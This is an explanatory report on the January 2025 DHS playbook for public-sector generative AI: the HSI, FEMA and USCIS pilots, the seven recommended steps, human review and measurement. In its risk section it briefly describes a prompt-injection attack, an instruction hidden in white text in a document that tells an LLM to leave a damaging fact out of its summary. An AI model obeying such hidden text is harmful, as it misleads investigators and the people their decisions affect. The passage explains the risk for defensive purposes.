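# The DHS Playbook for Public Sector Generative AI Deployment (January 2025)

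## What the playbook is and where it came from

The *Playbook for Public Sector Generative Artificial Intelligence Deployment* is a guide for federal, state and local government officials on using generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it on 7 January 2025, drawing on three pilots it ran in 2024 in criminal investigation, disaster planning and immigration officer training. DHS (2025) announced it under a shorter name, the "Generative AI Public Sector Playbook".

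The playbook has seven steps, from choosing a use for the technology to collecting feedback from users. According to Government Technology's *DHS Releases Playbook for Public-Sector AI Deployment*, DHS explains each step, describes how it carried out the step itself and lists actions other organisations can take. The playbook also includes a glossary, a template for proposing an AI pilot and a sample dashboard of measures that managers can use to track a project's progress.

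DHS aimed the playbook at both beginners and agencies that already used AI. In it, DHS promises "to meet organizations wherever they are in their journey", as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS unveils 'playbook' for deployment of AI by the public sector*. The law firm Alston & Bird counts DHS among the intended users and suggests that private companies, including federal contractors, could model their programmes on the playbook.

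No city, state or federal agency has to follow the playbook. DHS calls it a "guide" and a "resource" that makes recommendations, and its announcement sets no deadline, penalty or funding condition. Some coverage makes the playbook sound stricter. Biometric Update, for example, writes that it "mandates human oversight" of what the AI produces. Federal agencies did have binding rules on AI at the time, but those came from the White House and its budget office, and the playbook did not change them.

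This account of the playbook is based on DHS's announcement and on summaries by the trade press and law firms, not on the playbook's text.

### The technology and the agencies

All three pilots used large language models (LLMs), the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. It answers a request by producing a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time.

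The same method explains why an LLM can state falsehoods fluently. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Joe Biden's order on AI, defines generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data". A false sentence can have the same structure as a true one, so an LLM may invent a date or regulation and state it in the same assured prose as a correct answer. This error, called a hallucination, is one reason for human review, in which a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. DHS already used human review with commercial chatbots. Its public inventory of AI uses (DHS, 2025) lists first drafts for a human to review among the approved tasks.

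DHS is an unusual place to test one technology because its agencies, which it calls components, do very different work. The government formed the department from twenty-two agencies after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the department had about 260,000 staff by 2023, according to the speech in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). Three components ran the pilots.

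Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is a law enforcement division of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its agents investigate crimes such as fentanyl trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children. HSI tried using an LLM to search and summarise investigative reports.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the federal response to disasters and gives grants for work that limits the damage from future ones. To get some of these grants, a local government needs a hazard mitigation plan, which describes the risks it faces and how it plans to reduce them. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS unveils 'artificial intelligence roadmap' for testing AI technology's potential* (2024) explains that these plans can be long and hard to produce for communities with few resources. FEMA tried using an LLM to help draft them.

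United States Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for immigration benefits, including permanent residence, citizenship and asylum. Its officers interview refugees and asylum seekers, who may speak through an interpreter. The USCIS pilot let officers practise these interviews with an LLM.

### From a task force to a playbook

The playbook's history begins in April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. In a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas announced the department's first Artificial Intelligence Task Force, according to the council's transcript. He opened the speech by reading out a chatbot's answer to a question about how threats to the country had changed, and he told the audience that AI fascinated him and that he was "greatly concerned for its capacity for error".

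The task force's first assignments concerned DHS's own operations, and advice to other governments came later. Mayorkas wanted AI to help screen cargo, identify imports made with forced labour and detect fentanyl shipments. Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) adds digital forensics against child abuse to the list and reports that the group had 60 days to submit its milestones. Fentanyl and child exploitation carried over into HSI's 2024 pilot.

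Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, and Dimitri Kusnezov, its under secretary for science and technology, led the Task Force. In a letter of 15 May 2023, Nancy Mace, who chaired the House Oversight Committee's technology subcommittee, welcomed the Task Force's goal but complained that Mayorkas's founding memorandum of 20 April did not mention border security (House Oversight Committee, 2023). She also feared that another body would further fragment the federal approach to AI.

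By September the Task Force had produced two policies, which DHS (2023) announced together with Hysen's appointment as its first Chief AI Officer. One gave general principles for buying and using AI, and prohibited systems that support decisions by improperly considering race, religion, nationality and similar traits. The other required DHS to test every use of face recognition for bias and barred officers from treating a match as the sole basis for an enforcement action. Unlike the later playbook, these policies were rules for DHS's own components. The department's civil rights office also led a Responsible Use Group, which assessed the risks of Task Force projects. An audit by DHS's inspector general, reported by Biometric Update, found "limited evidence" for the department's view that its AI use complied with federal requirements.

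Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. In a passage that bore directly on the pilots, Biden discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI. They should instead restrict particular services where a risk assessment called for it and, with safeguards, give staff access at least for experiments and for routine tasks that posed little risk to people's rights. Biden also directed the White House budget office to write rules for agencies' use of AI, told agencies to appoint chief AI officers (DHS had done so six weeks before) and began a government-wide effort to recruit AI specialists. DHS later wrote in the playbook, as quoted by Biometric Update, that it began its pilots "in alignment with Executive Order 14110".

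DHS announced the pilots on 18 March 2024 as part of its first Artificial Intelligence Roadmap, a plan for 2024. In an opening letter, Mayorkas and Hysen called it the "most detailed AI plan put forward by a federal agency to date" (Washington Technology, *DHS unveils new AI roadmap*, 2024). The plan had three lines of effort: using AI responsibly within DHS, promoting AI safety across the country, and building partnerships with other governments, companies and researchers.

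Offices across DHS had sent in dozens of pilot proposals, according to SecurityInfoWatch, and Hysen selected the three that would best help the department evaluate how well LLMs and generative AI worked there. Each pilot team was to work with specialists in privacy, cybersecurity and civil rights from development through evaluation. DHS intended to use the findings to shape its own AI policies.

Mayorkas also hoped to show that AI could advance DHS's work significantly, not just incrementally. GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS AI Roadmap Outlines Trustworthy Development Plan* quotes him as saying, "We're seeking to demonstrate how AI can advance our mission." The playbook's case studies are DHS's own accounts of its projects, and a department that sets out to demonstrate a technology's value is not a disinterested judge of its own trials. Mayorkas did acknowledge that the outcome would teach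 the department how to use AI.

Local governments also had reasons to follow the DHS pilots. FEMA's pilot was meant for them, since they write the hazard mitigation plans. In *Department of Homeland Security unveils new Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, written for the National Association of Counties, Mattson and Freel thought that sheriffs' offices might be able to adapt HSI's system and that counties might copy the USCIS approach to training. Their article appeared almost ten months before DHS published the playbook, its guide for readers such as local governments.

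DHS needed people who could build and test AI systems to carry out its plans. In February 2024 it had begun recruiting an AI Corps of 50 specialists, modeled on the US Digital Service, a federal unit that brought technologists into government. Alder reports in *DHS seeks 50 artificial intelligence experts for new AI Corps* that the team sat in Hysen's office and served the whole department. Mayorkas went to Mountain View, California, to recruit in person. He spoke there of "an underlying impatience on my part" to show that government could do whatever the private sector could, but he also said "trust is earned" when speaking of the public's confidence in DHS's use of AI, according to Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* (2024).

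Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* reported in June that more than 3,000 people had applied to the AI Corps. The first recruits came from technology companies, start-ups, consultancies and other parts of government. DHS (2024) named Michael Boyce as director. Boyce had run innovation work in the USCIS directorate for refugees and asylum, then moved to the White House budget office and helped write the part of Executive Order 14110 on federal use of generative AI. That policy let agencies experiment with the technology, and the specialists he now led would help with the experiments.

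On 30 October 2024, the first anniversary of Biden's order, DHS reported that it had completed the first phase of the pilots and called the tests successful. By then it had hired 31 of the planned 50 specialists, some of whom had helped HSI build its tool, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024). The projects were at different stages, however, and FEMA still appeared to be in a preliminary phase with the technology, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*.

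The department moved quickly on AI in its last weeks under Biden. In November it issued voluntary guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and in December it launched DHSChat, a chatbot for its own staff, as MeriTalk notes. It also updated its AI use case inventory, the list of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. The playbook followed in January, ten weeks after the report on the pilots.

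In the announcement, Mayorkas said DHS wanted to help state and local leaders adopt AI in their work and to draw them into a "responsible, mission-focused culture of innovation". Hysen said he wanted to let other agencies use AI for their missions while protecting the rights and privacy of the people they serve.

Both were speaking for an administration with 13 days left in office. When the playbook was released, Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* pointed out that Donald Trump had already said he would repeal Biden's order. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president. DHS had promised in its announcement to keep sharing lessons from its AI projects, but whether it did would be up to the new administration.

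## The three pilots and what they showed

In March 2024, DHS expected the three pilots to cost about $5 million, probably in total. Accounts differ on whether the figure covers all three or each one, but FedAgent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* and The Hill's *DHS to test AI for immigration officer training, disaster planning*, which cites the New York Times, both give it for the three together. None of the accounts found divides the sum among the pilots or gives DHS's final spending.

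DHS worked with the LLM developers Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and used cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to FedAgent.

DHS had promised results by the end of the year and published them in its 30 October fact sheet. Washington Technology and FedScoop quote a few sentences from it on each pilot.

### HSI: searching and summarising investigative reports

HSI wanted its LLM to make summaries faster and more accurate, and to find what OODA Loop's *Dept of Homeland Security Embraces AI* (2024) calls "contextually relevant information" in reports. A fact that matters to one investigation may be in a report that another office wrote years earlier. By October, HSI had also tried using LLMs to identify key words and phrases across different documents, Washington Technology reported.

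An ordinary keyword search looks only for the words the user types, so a search for "fentanyl" will miss a report in which a witness talks only about "blues", a street name for counterfeit pills that often contain the drug. *Smarter Search for Law Enforcement*, a study of search methods for police reports, lists slang, abbreviations, synonyms and paraphrases among the things keyword searches handle badly. Investigators can search again with other words, but only if they think of those words.

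Search by meaning avoids this problem by comparing numbers instead of words. A language model turns each passage in the files into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the investigator's question in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest. A question about fentanyl pills can then bring up the report about "blues", even though they share no words.

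In *Smarter Search for Law Enforcement*, search by meaning beat keyword search by 56 percentage points in retrieval accuracy. The study used synthetic reports, so results on real case files may differ. Search by meaning can do worse than keyword search on exact strings such as telephone numbers and number plates. It also returns the nearest passages even when none of them is relevant, unless its designers set a similarity cut-off.

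After the search finds the passages, an LLM can summarize them. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) discusses this combination, called retrieval-augmented generation, as a way for investigative journalists to get through large document collections. The summary can cite its sources, so a reader can check a doubtful sentence against the original. However, if the search misses an important report, the citations will not reveal the omission. None of the accounts found describes HSI's tool in enough detail to tell whether it worked this way.

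DHS's main reported finding from the HSI pilot was that open-source models "provided the flexibility necessary to experiment and measure effectiveness", according to Washington Technology. DHS often uses "open-source" to mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers.

The quoted passages do not explain the remark, but such models have clear advantages for a test. A team can keep sensitive files on its own machines, which mattered at DHS because its policy barred employees from putting protected internal data into commercial generative AI tools (Federal News Network, 2024). The team can also adjust a model, or swap it for another, and run both on the same reports. And it can keep one version unchanged throughout the test. If a company hosts the model, it may update or withdraw it halfway through, and then the team cannot easily tell whether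 its own work or the company's changed the results.

DHS praised open-weight models for letting it measure effectiveness, but none of the accounts found includes a measurement. They therefore don't show that these models summarised HSI's reports more accurately than the alternatives.

The same gap affects the claims about criminal cases. When DHS announced the pilot, it believed the technology could be particularly valuable in detecting fentanyl and in finding the victims and perpetrators of child sexual abuse, according to FedAgent. The Roadmap said the tools "should enable investigators to rapidly uncover key information and patterns", as quoted by Federal News Network. Both statements were expectations. Ten months later, when DHS announced the playbook, it wrote that the pilots had tested applications that "enhanced investigative leads", and some coverage then reported better fentanyl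 and child exploitation investigations as a result the pilots had achieved.

DHS gave no figures in that announcement, such as how many leads the tool produced or how many held up, and did not say whether any led to an arrest, a seizure or the rescue of a child. In October it had said only that HSI would "continue to test and optimize" open-source models for investigations, according to FedScoop, which suggests the tool was still in development. The gains in fentanyl and child exploitation cases are best treated as unproven until DHS publishes evidence for them.

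David Larrimore, who led the Chief Technology Officer Directorate in DHS's information office, spoke more candidly about the pilots at an IBM event in November 2024. He said the hardest part was recognising the state of the department's data: "not to use the term garbage but it was garbage" (MeriTalk, 2024). Staff had to work "really, really hard" before the LLMs could use it well. Larrimore did not say which pilot had the worst data. The problem would be serious for a tool like HSI's, since a search can only find what the files record legibly. An agency that wants to copy the tool should expect to spend money on its records before the model brings any benefit.

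### FEMA: drafting hazard mitigation plans

FEMA named its pilot the Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities, or PARC. It chose communities in two of its ten regions, Region II (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) and Region VI (Texas and four neighbouring states). The communities there were diverse and at different stages of planning, according to FEMA's undated description of the pilot's aims, *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*.

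The grant programmes that require these plans include Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities and the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, which FEMA says allocated over $3 billion in fiscal year 2023. A small county without a plan can therefore miss out on money for flood defences or storm shelters. DHS hoped PARC would let more communities apply, as Washington Technology reported when the pilot began. A community with a plan must still propose a project and win the grant.

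PARC drew on publicly accessible FEMA documents and existing hazard mitigation plans for its drafts. Communities were to add data on their own population and environment to fit the drafts to local needs. FEMA expected to speed up only parts of the work, and wanted communities to spend the time they saved on consulting the public and deciding what to do about their risks. This division of labour is sensible because an LLM can draft the description that makes up much of a plan, but choices such as whether to raise a road or move a pumping station should be made by the people who will live with the results.

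A draft that draws on other towns' plans can still describe the wrong problem convincingly, such as river flooding in a town whose real problem is blocked storm drains. A longtime local planner would notice, but a new employee might not. FEMA says "rigorous data checks" and human review keep PARC's output accurate, but it gives no results from those checks.

FEMA also gave the pilot communities online AI training and written job aids. These covered how to write effective requests to the tool, what it could do and its limits. FEMA's stated lesson from the pilot was that improving users' understanding of AI and getting feedback directly from communities was "an important first step" to bringing generative AI into an existing process, as quoted in Washington Technology.

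That finding follows from who the users were. HSI and USCIS were testing tools on their own staff, but PARC's users worked for other governments and would have to judge each draft and answer for the finished plan. FEMA could not judge the drafts for them, because they knew the local facts and FEMA often did not. They could tell FEMA which parts of a draft were useless, and they needed to know that a fluent paragraph might be false. The communities with the most to gain from the tool are also likely to have the fewest people to check its drafts.

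It is still a lesson about what must happen before such a tool can succeed. In its January announcement, DHS said its applications had "assisted local governments with hazard mitigation planning". It did not say how many governments they had assisted or how much of any plan those governments kept. No completed plan, approval or grant application from PARC appears in any of the accounts found.

FEMA approves the plans, so it could measure some of this by comparing how often it returns drafts written with PARC and other drafts for revision. The comparison would need care, because a tool that draws on FEMA's guidance and on earlier plans may become good at producing text that meets FEMA's requirements, and a plan can meet those requirements but still be of little use in a flood.

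### USCIS: practising interviews with refugees

An interview with a refugee applicant lasts roughly three hours. To train new officers, USCIS often pulled experienced staff from their normal work to play refugees in mock interviews, AI Corps director Michael Boyce told a conference in July 2024, according to Washington Technology's *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech*. Mayorkas called the training "labor-intensive", according to iTnews Asia's *US explores AI to train immigration officers on talking to refugees*.

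In the pilot, an LLM played a refugee applicant. The trainee officer typed a question, read the LLM's answer, and decided what to ask next. The answers were new each time, so officers could practise repeatedly without learning a script. DHS told Reuters that AI would not make immigration decisions, iTnews Asia reports.

DHS had originally described a broader project, in which USCIS would build an interactive application to generate training materials for each officer's needs and cover the policies and laws relevant to the job. According to FedAgent, the application was meant to help trainees understand and remember the material, make more accurate decisions and need less retraining. The accounts of the October results concern the practice interviews and don't cover those three goals.

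Boyce said of the LLM's simulated applicants, "I also want them to hallucinate." Answers in real interviews, especially those held through an interpreter, have gaps and inconsistencies, so an applicant who gave complete and consistent answers would be poor practice. Boyce also wanted the LLM to talk about murder and persecution, which developers often restrict in commercial chatbots, because officers hear about them at work. Traumatised people are often slow to describe what happened to them, so the department was also "teaching the machine to be reticent", as Washington Technology quotes Mayorkas.

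The same behaviour would be a serious fault in HSI's tool, because investigators may rely on its output as fact. If an LLM adds a detail to a summary, such as a suspect's presence at a certain address, an investigator may assume a colleague recorded it and act on it, and agents could end up at the wrong house. When the simulated refugee mentions an address, there is no real person or house involved, and no one will rely on the answer as fact. The trainee only needs a story to ask questions about, and it can be invented.

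By that test, some invention would be harmful in the USCIS tool as well. Mayorkas said the AI would have information about conditions in particular countries to help officers, according to iTnews Asia. If the LLM made up a militia, a law against some religion, or a point of asylum policy, a trainee could carry the false belief into a real interview. USCIS therefore needed a model that could freely invent an applicant's story while keeping country conditions and asylum policy accurate, and an LLM does not reliably keep the two apart. None of the accounts found explains how USCIS dealt with this.

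The simulated mistakes may also have been the wrong kind. A refugee may contradict an earlier answer because of trauma, poor interpretation or a lie, and part of the officer's job is to work out which. An LLM may contradict itself because it no longer takes into account something it produced an hour earlier. Practice with such mistakes could teach officers to be patient with a muddled account, or to look for patterns that real applicants do not show. Typing also leaves out pauses, tone of voice and the interpreter. A colleague playing the refugee can supply some of these, which is a reason to keep some of the old mock interviews.

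DHS reported positive feedback from the officers who took part, particularly on how usable and accessible the tool was, and began looking at generative AI as a "supplemental tool" for other kinds of training, according to Washington Technology. At the IBM event, Mohamad Ali, who headed the company's consulting business, called the USCIS pilot "probably by far the most successful" of the three. Larrimore agreed and said USCIS was confident that the tool would be effective for training in the long term, MeriTalk reports.

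The officers' opinion is the best evidence here, since they used the tool. Ali and Larrimore both had reasons to speak well of AI projects, because Ali sold such services and Larrimore was an official of the department that ran the trial. But the officers were judging whether the tool was easy to use, and a trainee can find a practice interview convenient and still learn less from it than from an hour with an experienced colleague. In the passages these outlets quote, DHS did not say how many officers took part or how it chose them.

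### The pilots as evidence

The accounts found give no sample size, comparison group, error rate or number of hours saved for any of the three pilots. DHS said its AI Corps had "conducted extensive evaluations across multiple priority projects", according to Washington Technology, but the AI Corps had helped HSI create its tool, so it was not an independent evaluator. The Roadmap also promised a testbed to provide "independent assessment services" to DHS components, Federal News Network reported, but none of the accounts found mentions the testbed assessing the pilots.

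Small trials like these can show that a project is feasible. DHS announced the pilots in March 2024 and by October had tested a tool in each of three very different agencies. Larrimore said the work had produced "technical infrastructure and knowledge" that other parts of the department could use in their own tests, according to MeriTalk. An agency that doubts it could build such a tool can take some encouragement from that. Trials can also show whether users accept a tool. The USCIS reviews are evidence of acceptance, though people who agree to try new software may like it more than their colleagues would.

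Accuracy is harder to establish because someone must already know the right answers. For HSI, experienced investigators could read old reports, mark the ones relevant to each of a list of questions, and count how many the tool found and how many it missed. They could then check its summaries against the reports line by line. Any estimate of hours saved would need to account for the time spent checking, since a summary produced in ten seconds saves little if an investigator must reread the whole file before trusting it.

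An agency also needs a comparison to learn whether a tool improves anyone's work. USCIS could randomly assign trainees to practise with either the LLM or a colleague, then have assessors score their later interviews without knowing how each trainee had practised. This would test interviewing skill, but to learn whether refugees received fairer or more accurate decisions, USCIS would have to follow real applications through to their outcomes.

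## The seven steps the playbook recommends

The pilots support some of the playbook's seven steps better than others. Some of the advice came from what happened in the pilots, while other parts are good management for any large software project. Alston & Bird gives one of the fullest public accounts of the steps.

### 1. Choose a narrow use that serves the mission

DHS advises an agency to start with a small pilot that improves one specific process before building generative AI into work its mission depends on. The agency should find an executive sponsor early, someone whose office could benefit from the pilot. According to Alston & Bird, before deployment it should also work out what money, staff, data and technology it needs and decide how it will judge success. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Issues Guide for Public Sector AI Deployment*, adds that the agency should check the project's likely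 value against its priorities.

The pilots give the most support to the advice about data, because DHS's poor records held them back. They give weaker support to the advice to start with a narrow scope. USCIS had planned a broad training application, but DHS reported results only for the practice interviews. Although DHS praised that pilot the most, one case can't show that the narrow scope was the reason.

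Setting success criteria beforehand is generally good practice because a team that chooses its measure afterwards can pick whichever figure looks best, and a sponsor whose office wants the tool may not object. None of the accounts found gives the criteria DHS set for its own pilots, so outsiders can't tell what DHS counted as success.

### 2. Build a coalition and adapt existing governance

A sponsor can start a pilot, but other offices can delay or stop it. DHS advises agencies to win the support of leaders in risk management, compliance and oversight. Alston & Bird reports that DHS also advises them to adapt their existing governance so that a wide range of offices has a say on AI. A city could, for example, assign AI governance to the committee that reviews its software purchases.

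As planned, privacy and civil liberties specialists worked with DHS's own pilot teams, according to Biometric Update. Early involvement matters because some mistakes are much easier to avoid than to undo. If a privacy officer first sees a search tool for case files a week before launch, the team may already have loaded sealed files that most users have no right to read. At the first meeting, the officer could have asked the team to build in access limits.

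The pilots show that DHS could run mixed teams like these, but not that the teams built safer tools. None of the accounts found describes a privacy or civil liberties specialist catching a risk or changing a design.

A specialist who has spent months helping to build a tool may find it hard to recommend scrapping it. The White House budget office, OMB, addressed this problem in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies. Its strictest requirements cover high-impact uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who took no part in development must review it.

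OMB also requires large agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with members from offices such as privacy, civil rights, budget and legal counsel. It lets them use an existing body, much as DHS had suggested. A county with one lawyer and no privacy officer can't set up such a board, but it can ask someone from another department to review the tool before launch.

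### 3. Assess existing tools and choose a model

DHS advises agencies to look at the tools and infrastructure they already have, then consider commercial, open-source and open-weight models. With a commercial model, an agency usually sends its requests to a supplier's computers and pays for what it uses. Unlike an open-weight model, an open-source model in the strict sense also comes with the code and information about training data that others would need to study or rebuild it.

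HSI's pilot supports part of this advice, since DHS found that open models let the team experiment. Biometric Update also connects open-weight models with offline use in sensitive work such as criminal investigations. But HSI had help from the AI Corps, and an agency without staff to install, secure and maintain such a model may be safer with a commercial service.

An agency that buys a service still has to test it. When federal agencies lack access to a model's code or data, OMB tells them to send the model requests and examine the answers, or to give the supplier test data and obtain the results.

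An agency may not keep the same model for long. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress told a conference that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment" and that many tools had improved dramatically within a year (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that keeps its own test questions with known correct answers can run them on each new model and switch when one performs better.

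### 4. Use AI responsibly

The playbook, as quoted by Nextgov, names three kinds of risk: adversaries may use generative AI, adversaries may attack an agency's generative AI systems, and the agency may implement the technology badly. DHS used almost the same grouping in its 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

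An adversary might use an LLM to write hundreds of plausible false claims for disaster aid. An agency faces this risk even if it has never bought an AI tool. An adversary could also attack the agency's own system by hiding an instruction in a document, in white text on a white page, for the LLM to leave a damaging fact out of its summary. Bad implementation can cause harm without an attacker, since the LLM may hallucinate or an employee may paste a confidential file into a public chatbot. Alston & Bird lists inaccuracy, discrimination, harm to privacy and biased data among the risks that agencies should look for.

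DHS has reported implementation problems in the pilots, such as messy data and users who needed training. The accounts found describe no attack on any of the three tools, so the playbook's advice on adversaries is based on DHS's wider security work.

The best-known safeguard in the playbook is human review. According to Alston & Bird's summary, agencies should include human review where necessary, and generative AI outputs "should not be used as the sole basis for critical decisions". This is advice to other agencies, but the following week DHS issued a directive forbidding its own staff to rely on AI outputs as the sole basis for enforcement actions or for denying government benefits, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*.

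An agency can satisfy a "sole basis" rule too easily. Suppose an officer reads only an LLM's summary of a long asylum interview, then refuses the application. Every fact behind the refusal came from the LLM, but the agency could still argue that the summary was not the sole basis because a person made the decision.

OMB's test is harder to get around. The test is whether the output is "a principal basis" for the decision, and a use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. (OMB exempts small, temporary pilots from its minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly treats a process as in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced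 it.

A reviewer who sees only an LLM's summary can catch some errors, such as conflicting dates, but can't see what the LLM left out. British officials ran into this problem when they tested an LLM that summarised asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Specialists checked every summary before it was used in the pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The remaining summaries did not point to the relevant passages in the transcript, and some decision-makers said they saved little time as a result.

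The British tool went into regular use in April 2026. The Home Office minister Norris (2026) explained in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim. If they do, the summary only helps them find their way around the file, and an omission does less damage. This standard takes more time, but it is much better than "not the sole basis", and other agencies could adopt it.

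Review often fails because reviewers lack time. The EDPS reports that employment advisers in Poland could overrule an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged them from overruling it. Experts can fail too, as in an experiment the EDPS describes in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

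Staff cuts make this worse. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access to the department's systems and continuous monitoring of its networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, which is part of DHS, argued at the same event for keeping humans involved.

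Rojas has a point that requiring review doesn't provide reviewers. But the controls he proposes limit what an AI agent can access. They could stop it from opening a payroll database, but they would not reveal that a summary had left out a witness's alibi.

An agency short of staff could use AI on fewer cases. It could also check every output where a mistake might deprive someone of liberty or income, and only a sample of the rest. If it gives each reviewer 200 summaries in an eight-hour day, each summary gets less than two and a half minutes, and the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the summary is right. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift and, for high-stakes decisions, an independent check by a second person.

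Some agencies have written firmer rules than the playbook's. The US Department of Transportation's policy (DOT, 2026) states that a qualified and responsible employee "shall" review and validate AI results used for the department's final action documents. The policy specifies who must check the results, but that employee still needs the source documents and enough time to read them.

### 5. Measure and monitor

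DHS advises agencies to judge a pilot using both quantitative and qualitative measures of its effect on the mission, its value and how well oversight works. According to Alston & Bird, DHS also advises them to monitor these measures during the pilot, report them to stakeholders and use them to improve the tool.

Time saved is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agency uses an LLM to write 1,000 summaries. Each summary saves an employee 10 minutes, but checking it against the original takes 6. Twenty of the summaries contain a serious error.

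| What the agency does | Hours saved | Serious errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every summary and catches every error | about 67 | 0 |
| Checks every summary and catches half the errors | about 67 | 10 |
| Checks nothing | about 167 | 20 |

On a dashboard that shows only hours saved, checking nothing looks two and a half times as good as checking everything. Careful and careless reviewers also look the same, because both save 67 hours.

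Skipping the checks saves 100 hours but lets through 20 errors, or one error for every five hours saved. If correcting an error takes more than five hours on average, the agency loses time by not checking. Some errors also do harm that can't be measured in hours.

To fill in the last column, an agency has to know how many errors its reviewers miss, but missed errors don't show up in its records. The EDPS's checklist suggests planting errors and recording how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the agency can estimate that they also catch about 80% of the real ones, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot. In the example, about four of the 20 errors would then get through.

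The British asylum trial is an example of a real comparison. Decision-makers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality. These results are much more useful than a time figure alone, but they have limits. Staff logged their own times, the offices were not representative of all asylum offices, and there were too few cases to check fully for unequal effects on different groups. The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent removing bad summaries beforehand.

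By contrast, a State Department official estimated in October 2026 that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week on average, Will reports. The estimate may be right, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

DHS's own pilots do little to support this step because DHS has published no measurements from them. The playbook's sample dashboard may be a useful starting point, as long as it shows errors and missed errors next to the hours.

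### 6. Train staff and hire specialists

DHS advises agencies to teach their staff what generative AI can do, where it fails and what risks it brings. Agencies should then identify the technical skills a project needs and retrain employees, hire new ones or work with outside organisations, Alston & Bird reports.

The pilots support this step better than they support most of the others. FEMA concluded that users needed to understand AI better early on, and HSI built its tool with help from the AI Corps. Neither pilot shows how much training is enough.

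Few local governments could attract specialists as DHS did for its AI Corps. A town will more often rely on a supplier, which may then be the only party that understands the tool. The town needs at least one employee who can test the supplier's claims, even if nobody on staff can build a model.

Staff need more than general lessons about AI. For high-impact uses, OMB requires training specific to the system and to how staff use it. An investigator who uses a search tool needs to know that it can miss a report entirely. A planner who uses a drafting tool needs practice spotting generic paragraphs that could apply to any town in the state. The EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures, and reassessing the review procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

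Staff must also keep the skills that the tool replaces. An experienced asylum officer has learned what to look for in a transcript by reading hundreds of them. A new officer who starts with summaries may never learn this, and will then be a poor judge of whether a summary has missed something. The EDPS's checklist includes a periodic test of how well staff decide without the system's help. An agency could also have new employees do the work unaided for their first few months.

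### 7. Test with users and gather feedback

In the last step, DHS advises agencies to identify the people who will use a tool and test it with them repeatedly throughout development. Agencies should also keep other interested parties informed and act on their comments where appropriate, according to Alston & Bird.

This advice has a clear basis in the pilots, since FEMA and USCIS both gathered feedback from users and DHS drew lessons from it. But users can like a tool that gives them too little information, so an agency that asks only whether the tool helps can miss the problem. In the British trial's survey, 77% of respondents felt the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. Only 26 people answered, so the percentages are rough.

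The people whose cases an agency decides usually don't use its tools, but they may know best when a summary is wrong. EIN, a British immigration law website, reports that lawyers warned in a legal opinion that the Home Office's tools may "filter out" crucial information. The lawyers said that asylum seekers don't see the output, and understood that they aren't told about the AI either.

OMB requires US agencies, where appropriate, to let the public comment on high-impact uses of AI and to offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An appeal comes after the harm, but an agency could give asylum applicants the summaries of their own interviews before it decides their cases, and ask them what is missing. It can't show a suspect the summary of an open investigation.

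## How it was received and what DHS did next

The trade press welcomed the playbook without scrutinising its advice. MeriTalk and Government Technology mostly summarised the recommendations and quoted Mayorkas and Hysen. Biometric Update went into more detail and ended by calling the playbook "a critical step forward", but it quoted nobody outside DHS.

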